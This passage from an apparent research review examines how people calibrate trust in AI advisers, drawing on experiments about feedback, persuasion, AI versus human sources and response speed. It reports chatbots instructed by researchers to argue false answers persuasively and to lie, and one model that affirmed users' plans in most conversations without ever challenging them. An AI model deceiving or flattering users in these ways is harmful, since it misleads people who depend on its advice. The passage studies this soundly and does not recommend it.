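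After one round, trust in the seven systems did not differ reliably. By the fifth round, trust followed the order of their accuracy, and after about 25 rounds it had settled. Trust grew in the systems that were at least 70% accurate and fell in the others. *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017) had already reported a similar pattern among 21 people who used systems that were 70% to 100% accurate. A system's failures changed their trust more than its successes did, and their trust changed more slowly as they became familiar with the system.

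The 70% figure is probably not a general threshold. *Do I Trust a Machine?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2018) describes what appears to be the 2017 experiment, in which the 70% system was the worst of the four. Trust in it fell as low as 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had rescaled each person's ratings so that their lowest became 0 and their highest became 1, so a system's score depended partly on which other systems the person had used.

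The inspectors' trust was more sensible than their choices. With only the light to go on, they should have followed it every time if it was right in more than half of cases, and done the opposite every time if it was right in fewer than half. Instead, their reliance rose gradually with the accuracy they perceived. Yu and colleagues summarise it as

share of advice followed = 0.521 + 0.47 × perceived accuracy

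In the last five rounds, people followed about 77% of the advice from systems they thought were 61–70% accurate. If such a system is right 70% of the time and people depart from its advice at random, they will be right 61% of the time (0.77 × 0.7 + 0.23 × 0.3). If they followed all of its advice, they would be right 70% of the time.

The inspectors did even worse with systems they believed were right at most 10% of the time. They still followed these systems in 45% of the last five rounds, although doing the opposite would have made them right at least 90% of the time if their belief was correct. An adviser that is always wrong about yes-or-no questions is as informative as one that is always right, as long as the user knows it. The inspectors hardly used this information and mostly treated bad advice as uninformative.

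People can be more selective about when to use advice if they know their own ability. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) gave people an aid for tasks such as judging which way a cloud of dots was moving, and told them it was right 70% of the time. Working alone, people typically got about 95% of the easy cases right and about 52% of the hard ones. They ignored the aid on the easy cases and relied on it for the hard ones, which was the best way to use it.

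Feedback can also make people's choices worse. Liang and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, in which participants judged from three grades whether a student had earned honours. A simple rule (honours for two or more A's) was right 70% of the time. The researchers warned some participants that most people could not beat 70% and that those who tried did a lot worse. Most participants still departed from the rule and scored lower than it did. They departed from it more when they received feedback, perhaps because they lost confidence in the rule when they saw it fail, as Dietvorst's participants did with their model.

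### Conversations with an adviser that is always wrong

Unlike a warning light, a chatbot can give reasons for a wrong answer and reply to objections. Jones and colleagues tested whether people still adjust their trust to an adviser's track record when it advises them in conversation.

Students at an American university first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. The level falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe but only its own volume once it sinks. In a trial run with 90 other students, 19% got this right. Average accuracy over all 30 questions was 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

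Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each question. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but the students' instructions described it only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct. Hidden instructions to GPT-4.5 specified which answer it should argue for and allowed it to lie.

The first four conversations established the adviser's record. They covered four questions that the student had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the correct answer in all four conversations, in two or in none. In every group, it agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice.

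In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student. The first two experiments used a question the student was unsure about, and the adviser was right for about half the students. The third used the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser was always wrong. Students learned the correct answer after every conversation in the first experiment and never did in the second. In the third, students were randomly assigned to receive this feedback or not. The table shows how often students accepted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

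| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Unsure, feedback (123 people) | Unsure, no feedback (128 people) | Confident and correct, feedback (106 people) | Confident and correct, no feedback (97 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

(The third experiment had 420 people in all. The other 217 saw only a bare statement of the adviser's answer, without a conversation.)

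With feedback, students clearly relied less on the adviser that had always been wrong. This change built up over the first four conversations. When the always-right adviser disagreed with them, students accepted its answer 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. For the always-wrong adviser, acceptance fell from 56% to 35%. It rose to 61% in the fifth conversation, probably because students were much less sure of their own answer to that question. The adviser that was right half the time fell in between, at 80%, but its differences from the other two could be due to chance.

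Without feedback, there was no detectable difference in persuasiveness between an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row and one that had been right four times. Acceptance neither rose nor fell during the second experiment. In the third, the always-wrong adviser was slightly more persuasive (48% against 38%), though this difference could easily be chance. The third experiment also resolves an objection to comparing the first two, which the researchers ran at different times with different students.

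The students' ratings of the adviser reflected its accuracy a little better than their choices did. In the second experiment, they rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how often the adviser had said something incorrect. They gave the always-right adviser 3.0 and the other two 4.0, even though nobody had told them the answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have been dimly aware of the errors, but not enough to act on them. They also mention that students may have instead judged the adviser by how often they had followed it.

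Even with feedback, students could not tell whether the always-wrong adviser was making honest errors or following instructions to mislead them. They rated the two explanations about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). The difference affects what they should expect next, because an ignorant adviser may do better on an easier question, while one instructed to mislead will not.

These were short conversations in a single session, and the students earned nothing for correct answers. People with more at stake might watch more closely for an adviser's errors, but they would still need some way to detect them.

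### Why trust is easier to lose than to earn

Students accepted the adviser's answers at a high rate from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to defer to it once it had proved itself. In the second experiment, acceptance was about 89% on uncertain questions, whatever the adviser's earlier record. A perfect record with feedback raised acceptance only to 95% in the first experiment, and four errors with feedback lowered it to 61%. In a fourth experiment, which compared human and AI advisers, people accepted the AI's answer in 83% of first disagreements. The researchers conclude that people start with high trust in these systems and lose it rather than gain it.

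A simple model of learning predicts the same pattern. Suppose someone begins with an expectation worth ten earlier cases, in which the adviser was right eight times and wrong twice. They then expect it to be right 80% of the time. Each new outcome adds one case to the tally:

expected accuracy = (8 + new successes) / (10 + new successes + new errors)

Four errors lower expected accuracy by 23 points, from 80% to 8/14, or 57%. Four successes raise it by only 6 points, to 12/14, or 86%. The errors have the larger effect even though the person gave every outcome the same weight, because someone who expects an adviser to be right learns little when it is. In general, if expected accuracy is m, one error lowers it m/(1 − m) times as much as one success raises it, or four times as much when m is 80%.

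So when failures move trust more than successes do, as in the factory experiment, this is not necessarily a bias. A person who expected an adviser to be right only half the time would learn as much from a success as from a failure.

The strength of the first expectation also matters. If it carried the weight of only five cases (four right and one wrong), four errors would lower expected accuracy to 4/9, or 44%. If it carried the weight of a hundred, they would lower it only to 80/104, or 77%. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that trust changes more slowly as people become familiar with a system. It also suggests that someone who has used a chatbot happily for years may hardly react to four errors in a row. That is reasonable if the errors were bad luck, but dangerous if the chatbot has got worse or the questions harder.

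Without feedback, the person has no successes or errors to add to the tally, so they may reasonably go on expecting 80% accuracy from an adviser that has been wrong every time. If they knew about the errors, expected accuracy under the model would fall to 8/17, or 47%, after seven in a row, and on a yes-or-no question they should then start to bet against the advice.

The claim that people lose trust rather than gain it holds less well for confident answers. In the third experiment, acceptance without feedback was 38% for the adviser that had been right and 48% for the one that had been wrong. Feedback raised the first figure by 29 points and lowered the second by 27, so the gain and the loss were about equal. On uncertain questions, acceptance was already near 90%, so it had little room to rise.

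Here the adviser used its good record to talk 67% of students out of a correct answer. The students may not have been foolish to switch, because the feedback had also shown them that two of their own four earlier confident answers were wrong. If a student expects the adviser to be right 86% of the time, as in the model after four successes, and treats their own 95% confidence as a 95% chance of being right, the formula for disagreements gives the adviser only a 24% chance of being right, and the student should keep their answer. But if the student concludes that their confident answers are right only half the time, the adviser's chance is 86%, and they should switch. The experiment can't show how much of the switching came from trust in the adviser and how much from students' doubts about their own answers.

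### Judging the advice itself

If people could recognise false arguments, they could judge advice without feedback or a published figure for the adviser's accuracy. The truth advantage measures this ability as how much more often people accept true advice than false advice. Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage on some questions but not others.

In the first conversation, the adviser had no record and the question was always one the student felt sure about. When the adviser disagreed with students in the first two experiments, they accepted its answer 84% of the time if it was true and 57% if it was false. By the final conversation, on questions students felt unsure about, true answers no longer had an advantage in either experiment. In the first experiment, students accepted 76% of true answers and 82% of false ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

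The third experiment's results are less consistent. Students accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones across the four early conversations without feedback, but only 65% and 59% in the first of those conversations. When students saw just a statement of the adviser's answer instead of having a conversation, they were no more likely to accept true answers than false ones.

To see what role confidence played, the researchers pooled conversations from all four experiments in which the truth of the advice did not depend on the adviser's record. They estimate a truth advantage of about 1 point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of the difference came from people whose first answer was right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the adviser's predicted success against them fell from 82% to 60%. Among people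 whose first answer was wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

This is good news only for people who are sure of a correct answer, which was uncommon. Participants gave at least 90% confidence to 21% of their initial answers, but 45% of those answers were wrong, so only about 12% of all initial answers were both that confident and correct. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were also no better at resisting the adviser's arguments about it.

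Some of the truth advantage may also arise because GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up the false position it was instructed to defend. For example, one question asked when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills it on day 10. When the adviser had to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Excluding all concessions made the overall truth advantage slightly smaller and no longer statistically clear, although its link with confidence became stronger. But good questioning may have led to some of the concessions, in which case excluding them understates the benefit of talking to the adviser.

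The students' doubts about particular answers did not make them distrust the adviser in general. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, they accepted 83% of the always-right adviser's answers when it disagreed with them, and 53% of the always-wrong adviser's. In the fifth, they accepted 90% and 89%, respectively. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

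According to the learning model, students without feedback had little evidence of the adviser's accuracy. Suppose such a student counts the adviser as right whenever they end up agreeing. The always-wrong adviser gave the same wrong answer as the student on two of the four questions. On the other two it disagreed, and students switched to its answer 53% of the time, so on average it seemed right about 3.1 times out of 4. The always-right adviser seemed right about 3.7 times out of 4. A student who began by expecting 80% accuracy would end up expecting 79% from the always-wrong adviser and 83% from the always-right one. An experiment with 128 people could hardly detect the effect of such a small difference.

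### Learning about human advisers without feedback

Older experiments were more encouraging. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) and Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) both found that people could tell good human advisers from bad ones without learning the correct answers. Jones and colleagues had expected their students to do the same, and they attribute the difference mostly to the kind of advice people received.

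In Yaniv and Kleinberger's study, people guessed the years of historical events, and the adviser gave a year and a range. Such advice contains many clues about how much the adviser knows. An adviser who dates the signing of the American constitution to 1450, or gives a range of 1100 to 2020, plainly knows little about it. A guess of 1778 is close enough to the truth (1787) to fit what many people half remember. An adviser who only has to choose between "up" and "down" for the water level in a pool gives no such clues. A chatbot may also make an implausible answer sound reasonable by inventing an explanation for it.

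Pescetelli and Yeung found that people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. This works when people are usually right. If a person is right with probability p and the adviser with probability q, and their errors are independent, then on yes-or-no questions

probability that they agree = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with an always-right adviser on 80% of questions and with an always-wrong one on 20%. The difference is obvious after a few dozen questions. But someone who is right only half the time will agree with any adviser on 50% of questions, however accurate the adviser is, so they can't judge the adviser by how often they agree. The students were in this position because the researchers had chosen two right and two wrong answers for the early conversations.

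The experiments therefore deliberately tested a hard case. People who ask about things they mostly understand have a better chance of noticing a poor adviser than these students had, but people who ask because they do not know the answer are in much the same position as the students. A chatbot's agreement with its users is also a poor guide to its accuracy if it tends to agree with them anyway, or if it has learned the same popular misconceptions.

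### Which everyday uses give feedback

Some uses of AI give feedback almost at once. A programmer can run the code a chatbot wrote, and a person who asks how to change a phone setting can quickly see whether the menu is where the chatbot said it was. Even this feedback is incomplete, because code can run without an error and still calculate a tax incorrectly.

For many other uses, feedback is slow or hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that people may wait a long time for the results of advice on money, diet or a career. In other cases, the result depends on many things besides the advice. An applicant who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the chatbot's changes to their letter were to blame or the employer had a stronger candidate. On historical, political and personal questions, people may never get a clear answer. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to confront a friend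 will see how the friend reacts, but can't find out what would have happened otherwise.

Outcomes can also be misleading. Suppose the man with the rice follows the chatbot's bad advice every week, and each meal has a one in twenty chance of making him ill. He then has about a 60% chance of eating ten such meals without getting ill. If he starts from an expected accuracy of 80% (8/10) and counts each of these meals as a success for the chatbot, he will reach 90% (18/20), although its advice was wrong all ten times. If he throws the rice away instead, he will never find out whether it was safe to eat.

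## Are people readier to accept wrong advice from an AI than from a person?

The man with the rice could have asked his sister instead, and she might have made the same mistake as the chatbot. Whether he would believe her as readily involves two questions. The first is whether the same sentence about reheating would convince him more if he thought a chatbot had written it. The second is whether differences in the advice itself would affect how much he believed it. His sister might text back "fine if you heat it properly", while the chatbot would probably explain temperatures and storage times.

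People might distrust anything labelled as AI and still accept an AI's advice because it argues its case better. Researchers test the label's effect by keeping the advice the same, or nearly the same, and changing its stated source. They test the effect of the advice itself by having AI and human advisers each make their own case, ideally for both right and wrong answers.

### What the label does

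In the weight experiment by Logg and colleagues, people moved further towards an identical number when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, found a larger gap between ChatGPT and human advisers. They had 87 students in Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles. People had written some, an old AI model had written others, and the rest began with human text and ended with the model's. The students estimated what percentage of each article was human-written, saw an adviser's estimate and gave a final one. The adviser was ChatGPT for 45 students and a fellow student for the other 42.

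Students gave ChatGPT's estimates an average weight of 0.59 and their peers' estimates 0.33. The advice from the two sources differed but was almost equally accurate, with average errors of about 28 percentage points. It consisted only of a number, so ChatGPT could not persuade students with an argument. The students' own first estimates were off by about 29 points. If all these errors were independent and unbiased, the best weight for either adviser would have been close to 0.5, so students gave ChatGPT slightly too much weight and their peers clearly too little.

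The extra weight makes bad advice more harmful. Suppose an article is 60% human-written, a student first guesses 50% and the adviser says 10%. With a weight of 0.59, the student's final guess is about 26%, and the error grows from 10 points to 34. With a weight of 0.33, the final guess is about 37%, and the error grows to 23 points. In Fu and Hanaki's regressions, good advice helped more when it came from ChatGPT than from a student, while poor advice from ChatGPT was less likely to help than poor advice from a student.

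How people weigh AI advice against human advice also depends on who the humans are. Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students in 2025. Students gave a weight of 0.55 to advice from linguists, 0.51 to advice from ChatGPT and 0.32 to advice from students in earlier sessions, so they treated ChatGPT much more like an expert than like another student. The linguists' estimates were slightly less accurate than ChatGPT's, perhaps because the researchers had not paid them for accuracy. The weight on ChatGPT was lower than in the first sessions, although students now used it more often in daily life. Fu and Hanaki suspect that people's beliefs about ChatGPT's ability to detect AI text had changed.

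Other experiments partly fit this pattern. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people were more likely to use advice labeled as coming from an AI than identical advice from peers, though a 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues found no such preference in numerical estimates. People often favor advice from human professionals over advice from an AI. In a 2022 study by Larkin and colleagues, people changed their medical and financial decisions more after advice from human experts. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes an experiment with 3,600 Americans, who preferred human analysts' forecasts of the stock market to an AI's. But Klingbeil and colleagues found that people followed ChatGPT more often than a human expert.

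An AI label can change how people feel about advice without changing whether they take it. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, a study of advice on personal and societal problems, participants rated advisers as less competent when they knew the advisers were AI, but there was no evidence that they rated the recommendations worse. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports a 440-person experiment in which people became less confident in their judgement when advice labelled as AI contradicted it. The drop was larger among people who rejected the advice, so someone who correctly rejects an AI's wrong answer may still become less confident in the right answer.

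### Preferring people but following the AI

When asked, most people say they would rather have advice from a person. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated their preference on ten topics from 0 (AI advice) to 100 (human advice), and the average was 63. They leaned towards AI only on technology and software, and their preference for people was strongest on dating and relationships.

These preferences poorly predict how people use advice. Ракурс, a Ukrainian news site, reported on research in which people's dislike of AI did not reduce its influence on them, because they found its advice useful.

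Preference and behaviour differed in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), which reports three experiments with 1,176 people who received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants in one experiment could choose an adviser for free, most chose the professional. The paper attributes this to people being unsure what an AI can do until they see its recommendation. Dietvorst's participants also had to choose before they saw any forecasts for the cases in question.

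Some evidence suggests that the preference for people affects decisions. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, from the American Marketing Association, describes a meta-analysis that separates people who judge advice as bystanders from people who must decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong preference for human advice among those who must decide. *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (HEC Paris, 2025) reports experiments with a large German savings bank, in which customers found an AI service's financial advice more persuasive when a person was also involved. So an AI label can put people off, but people who say they prefer human advice can still follow wrong advice from an AI.

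### When each adviser makes its own case

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues let AI and human advisers argue in their own words. Of the 386 participants, 140 received advice from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 123 from another participant. The procedure was otherwise the same as in the first experiment, with feedback after each of the five conversations. The adviser was right in either all of the first four conversations or half of them. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time.

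| Share of advice accepted | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 83% | 65% |
| Fifth conversation, true advice | 78% | 65% |
| Fifth conversation, false advice | 63% | 33% |
| Fifth conversation, adviser right in all four earlier ones | 90% | 51% |
| Fifth conversation, adviser right in two of four earlier ones | 55% | 45% |

People accepted wrong answers from the AI almost twice as often as from other people. Each figure for false advice comes from only about 60 or 70 conversations, but the 30-point gap is still very unlikely to be due to chance. Random switching can't explain much of the gap either, because participants had been 90% confident in their first answers on average, which puts its baseline rate at about 5%.

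The truth advantage was 15 points for the AI and 32 for human advisers. In signal detection terms, d′, which measures how well people told true advice from false, was 0.44 with the AI and 0.83 with human advisers. The bias measure c, which is lower when people accept advice more readily, was −0.55 with the AI and +0.03 with human advisers. People were clearly readier to accept whatever the AI told them. They may also have been worse at telling its true advice from its false advice, but the difference in truth advantage was not significant.

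Believing that an adviser is an AI probably explains little of the gap. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", but 94% of people who talked to the AI recognised it as one. People who talked to a human did no better than chance at telling which they had, and 53% thought they had talked to an AI. If people trusted advice more because they thought it came from an AI, this 53% should have accepted more of it than the others who talked to a human. Their acceptance rate was 51%, compared with 47% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

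The advisers' messages differed much more. The AI wrote messages about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. It was also better at defending a correct answer. When arguing for the truth, the AI made at least one false statement in 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for human advisers, one of whom wrote that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity".

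The human advisers also had a harder job than people who give advice in everyday life, because they had to defend an assigned answer that contradicted their own first answer about half the time. When they argued for a false answer, they succeeded in 26% of final conversations if they had not chosen that answer themselves and 43% if they had. People who give wrong advice in everyday life usually believe it, so 43% may be the better figure to compare with the AI's 63%. The gap is then 20 points rather than 30, though the numbers of conversations are small. Human advisers also conceded in 6% of conversations, while GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702.

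### Paid human persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025; also cited under Philipp Schoenegger, another lead author) gave human persuaders a stronger incentive in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paying them for getting people to choose an assigned answer. In the study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz, with money for correct answers. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 354 chatted with a paid human persuader. Each question had two options, and the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong one.

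When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a person. Some of them would have chosen it anyway, so their accuracy compared with people working alone is more informative:

| Quiz takers' accuracy | Alone | With Claude | With a paid person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 55.1% | 62.4% |

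Claude's false advice lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15.1 points, which is about 22% of the correct answers they would have given alone. False advice from human persuaders lowered it by 7.8 points, or 11%. But Claude's true advice also corrected about 41% of the mistakes people would have made alone, compared with 26% for human persuaders. If we treat these net changes as acceptance rates, d′ (the ability to tell true advice from false) is 0.56 with Claude and 0.58 with people, while c (reluctance to accept advice) is 0.51 and 0.93. This rough calculation suggests that quiz takers were about equally good at telling true advice from false with either persuader, but accepted more of both from Claude.

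The size of the gap depends on the model. In a second study, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese company. People chose its false answers 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for human persuaders on the same kinds of question. For true answers, the difference was too small to be clear. This comparison is weaker than the one in the first study because it reused that study's human persuaders.

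Liu and colleagues found in the chat logs that Claude used more words that express complete certainty, such as "totally" and "completely", and that persuaders who used more of these words were more successful. They estimate that this difference accounts for about 1.5 points of Claude's overall advantage of nearly 8. They caution that they only counted the words and didn't examine how persuaders used them, so the effect may come from something else about Claude's writing.

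Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found the same pattern when people chose between two virtual investment funds. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), 3,700 people took part, and both funds tracked the same index, but one paid more in every possible outcome, so it was the better choice whatever a person's attitude to risk. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%. When it promoted the better fund, that share rose by more than 20 percentage points. Paid human advisers also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

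In one version, the researchers presented the chatbot as a bank's AI and told participants that the bank could profit from their choice. Their university reported that this did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence (University of Bayreuth, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the view that people adjust their trust sensibly, because an adviser with a financial interest deserves more suspicion, and participants could in principle compare the funds themselves.

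Being generally readier to believe an AI than a stranger is easier to defend. Suppose someone knows they get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right. They expect a chatbot to get 80% right and a stranger 50%, with errors independent of their own. When an adviser disagrees with them, the chatbot's advice has an 80% chance of being right and the stranger's has a 50% chance. It is sensible to accept more of the chatbot's advice, even though that means accepting more of its mistakes.

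The human advisers in these experiments were mostly ordinary members of the public, so the results don't show that people would believe a chatbot over a doctor or an accountant. Jones and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which AI was about as effective as professional political consultants and expert debaters at changing people's political opinions, so its advantage over skilled persuaders may be small or absent.

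### A track record counts for more with an AI

In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the source of advice mattered more when the adviser had a perfect record than when the record was mixed. After four correct answers, people accepted the AI's advice 90% of the time and the human adviser's 51% of the time. After two correct answers out of four, the rates were 55% and 45%. If people adjust sensibly, the source should matter less once they know how accurate each adviser has been.

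A perfect record raised acceptance of the AI's answers from 74% in the first conversation to 90% in the fifth, but acceptance of human advisers' answers only from 50% to 51%. The first-conversation figures are for advisers who were right only half the time, which is the fairest baseline because advisers in the fifth conversation were also right about half the time. The increase for the AI is less certain if all first conversations are the baseline. A good record also made the AI's errors more dangerous, because about half of the answers in the fifth conversation were false, so people who accepted 90% of them must have accepted roughly 80% or more of the false ones.

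Liu and colleagues found a similar difference when persuaders lost credibility. They looked at quiz takers who remained at least 80% confident in a correct answer after the persuader had argued against it, and who had presumably noticed that the argument was bad. Afterwards, their compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, but their compliance with human persuaders barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each later question.

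Jones and colleagues offer two explanations. People may think an AI is more consistent than a person, and so rely more on its past performance to predict its next answer. Or human advisers may not have got credit for their right answers because they explained them badly. Participants estimated that human and AI advisers with perfect records had been wrong about equally often, but a perfect record raised reliability ratings only for the AI.

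*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, a 2026 study, offers some indirect evidence for the second explanation. It examined how people combine advisers' accuracy with the majority opinion and found no significant difference between human and AI advisers. If people generally treated an AI's accuracy as more informative than a person's, a difference should probably have appeared there too. But the task was different, so the question remains open.

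### Choices without a right answer

On a quiz question, an adviser may know something that the person doesn't, so the adviser's accuracy is a reason to defer. But accuracy on factual questions doesn't qualify an adviser to settle a choice about values, such as how much of a £97 prize to give to charity. The adviser can explain what the charity does with the money, but the decision also depends on how much the person cares about strangers compared with their own needs.

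This may help explain why Maier and colleagues found no difference in donations between participants who talked to an AI and those who talked to a person, although the 572 participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and more convincing. The researchers told participants truthfully which they would talk to. Everyone in the AI group believed what they were told, but only 64% of those who talked to a person did. The main results were the same among only the participants who believed it.

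The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also adapted its advice to the people it talked to. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested giving less than £37 on average, almost the same as human advisers. It affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged them. People have little reason to change a plan their adviser approves of, however convincing they find the advice.

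A real difference in influence would have been hard to see in the average donations. Suppose everyone initially planned to give £10 less than their adviser suggested, and they gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.6 and the human's 0.3, roughly as in Osaka. Donations would then differ by only £3, while the margin of error for each group's average was about £4. The researchers also found no difference when they adjusted for what people had planned to give before the conversation, which is a more sensitive test. Still, the experiment can't show what would happen if the AI pushed people towards an unusual choice.

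Earlier experiments with one-way advice give no sign that an AI influences moral choices more than a person does. Maier and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Leib and colleagues in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from an AI or a person. In a 2026 study by Babin and Chauhan, people preferred human advice in economic games and behaved more generously after it than after AI advice. But in a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants favoured the AI-generated advice in 57% of their choices.

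## Do speed and fluent wording make advice easier to accept?

The man with the rice would get the chatbot's answer within seconds, in tidy paragraphs, while his sister might take an hour to send one line. The chatbot could be called more efficient in several senses. Latency is how long he waits for the advice, and fluency is how easily it reads. He may also save the effort of looking the question up elsewhere, or decide sooner once the advice arrives. Any of these could make him readier to accept a wrong answer, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others, since he could get an instant reply and still think about it for ten minutes.

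### What people infer from a delay

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 people. In the first two, participants imagined working in university admissions or in sales and having to consult either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. Each person read six cases. In three, the prediction came "immediately" or in a couple of seconds, and in the others it came "after a long pause" or similar wording. They then rated how accurate they thought each prediction was. The third study repeated the sales task with extra questions about effort and difficulty.

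| Study | Slow colleague compared with a fast one | Slow algorithm compared with a fast one |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions (304 people) | +0.25 | −0.11 |
| Sales (302 people) | +0.15 | −0.14 |
| Sales with extra questions (486 people) | +0.85 | −0.14 |

(The figures are differences in rated accuracy, in standard deviations.)

People thought slow predictions were better than quick ones if they came from a colleague, but worse if they came from an algorithm. The effect for algorithms was small. In the third study, slow responses lowered the algorithm's rating from 4.91 to 4.69 on a seven-point scale and raised the colleague's from 3.34 to 4.85. The colleague's increase is probably inflated, because the rating question reminded participants that the response was "delayed" or "quick".

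Efendić and colleagues think people take a delay as a sign of effort, and that effort counts in an adviser's favour only when the task seems hard. They cite a 2004 study by Kruger and colleagues in which people rated a painting more highly if they believed it took the artist 18 hours instead of 4. In Efendić and colleagues' third study, 81% of participants said predicting sales was difficult for a person, and 79% said it was easy for an algorithm. Participants thought the slow colleague and the slow algorithm had both worked harder, but they gave only the colleague credit for it.

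This explains why people don't rate a slow algorithm higher for its apparent effort, but not why they rate it lower. Efendić and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people may suspect a bug.

Two further studies of 100 people each tested the role of difficulty. Participants read that a case was easy because nine or ten pieces of information were available, or very difficult because there were only one or two. On difficult cases, people rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones in both studies. On easy cases, they rated slow predictions as less accurate in one study and about the same in the other. Difficulty matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people still reacted differently to a slow colleague and a slow algorithm when the stated difficulty was the same.

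The last three studies looked only at algorithms. In one, 236 people rated an algorithm's forecasts for 12 real English football matches. Each person saw only fast forecasts or only slow ones. They rated the slow algorithm 0.44 points lower than the fast one at the first match and 0.78 points lower at the last. In another, people were more inclined to drop a slow prediction and ask a colleague instead (3.90 out of 7, against 3.48 for a fast prediction). A separate group who didn't know the response time averaged 3.54, so people seem to penalise slowness more than they reward speed.

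In the final study, 200 people saw forecasts for 12 matches, each with a response time of about 1–3 seconds or 11–13 seconds. They picked three forecasts and earned five pence for each that came true. Fast forecasts made up 63.5% of their picks. About half the forecasts were fast, so people chose roughly 32% of the fast ones and 18% of the slow ones.

The researchers had assigned the response times at random, so a fast forecast was no more likely to be right than a slow one. A preference for speed makes people accept more fast advice, whether it is right or wrong. In signal detection terms, it lowers c for fast advice without changing d′. This did not harm these participants on average, because the slow forecasts were just as good, but it would if the slower adviser were the better one.

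### Waiting for a chatbot

People in all of these studies only read about a delay. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) made people wait in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. Their chat program, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, held back the first word of every reply for 2, 9 or 20 seconds and then displayed the text at a fixed pace. The 240 participants, all regular users of AI, each did three tasks with the same delay throughout. Some did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others did advice tasks, such as working out what to tell a colleague who struggled to focus at home.

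People rated replies that came after 2 seconds as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those that came after 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also found replies more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19), but this is weaker evidence because the researchers tested seven ratings, and one such difference could easily arise by chance. Trust ratings did not differ detectably, but with only about 80 people for each waiting time, the experiment could have missed a difference as large as the one in thoughtfulness. The wait had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the AI's text.

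Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it to mean that the AI was thinking or processing, while 45% said it made little or no difference to them. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, mostly after the longest waits.

Waiting might have helped here and hurt in the earlier studies because people expected some tasks to be harder for a computer than others. They may think of a sales forecast as arithmetic, which a computer should do at once, but expect advice to a struggling colleague to take even a computer some time. Tan and colleagues did not ask how hard people thought the tasks were for an AI, so this is a guess. They also found no sign that waiting affected creative tasks and advice tasks differently.

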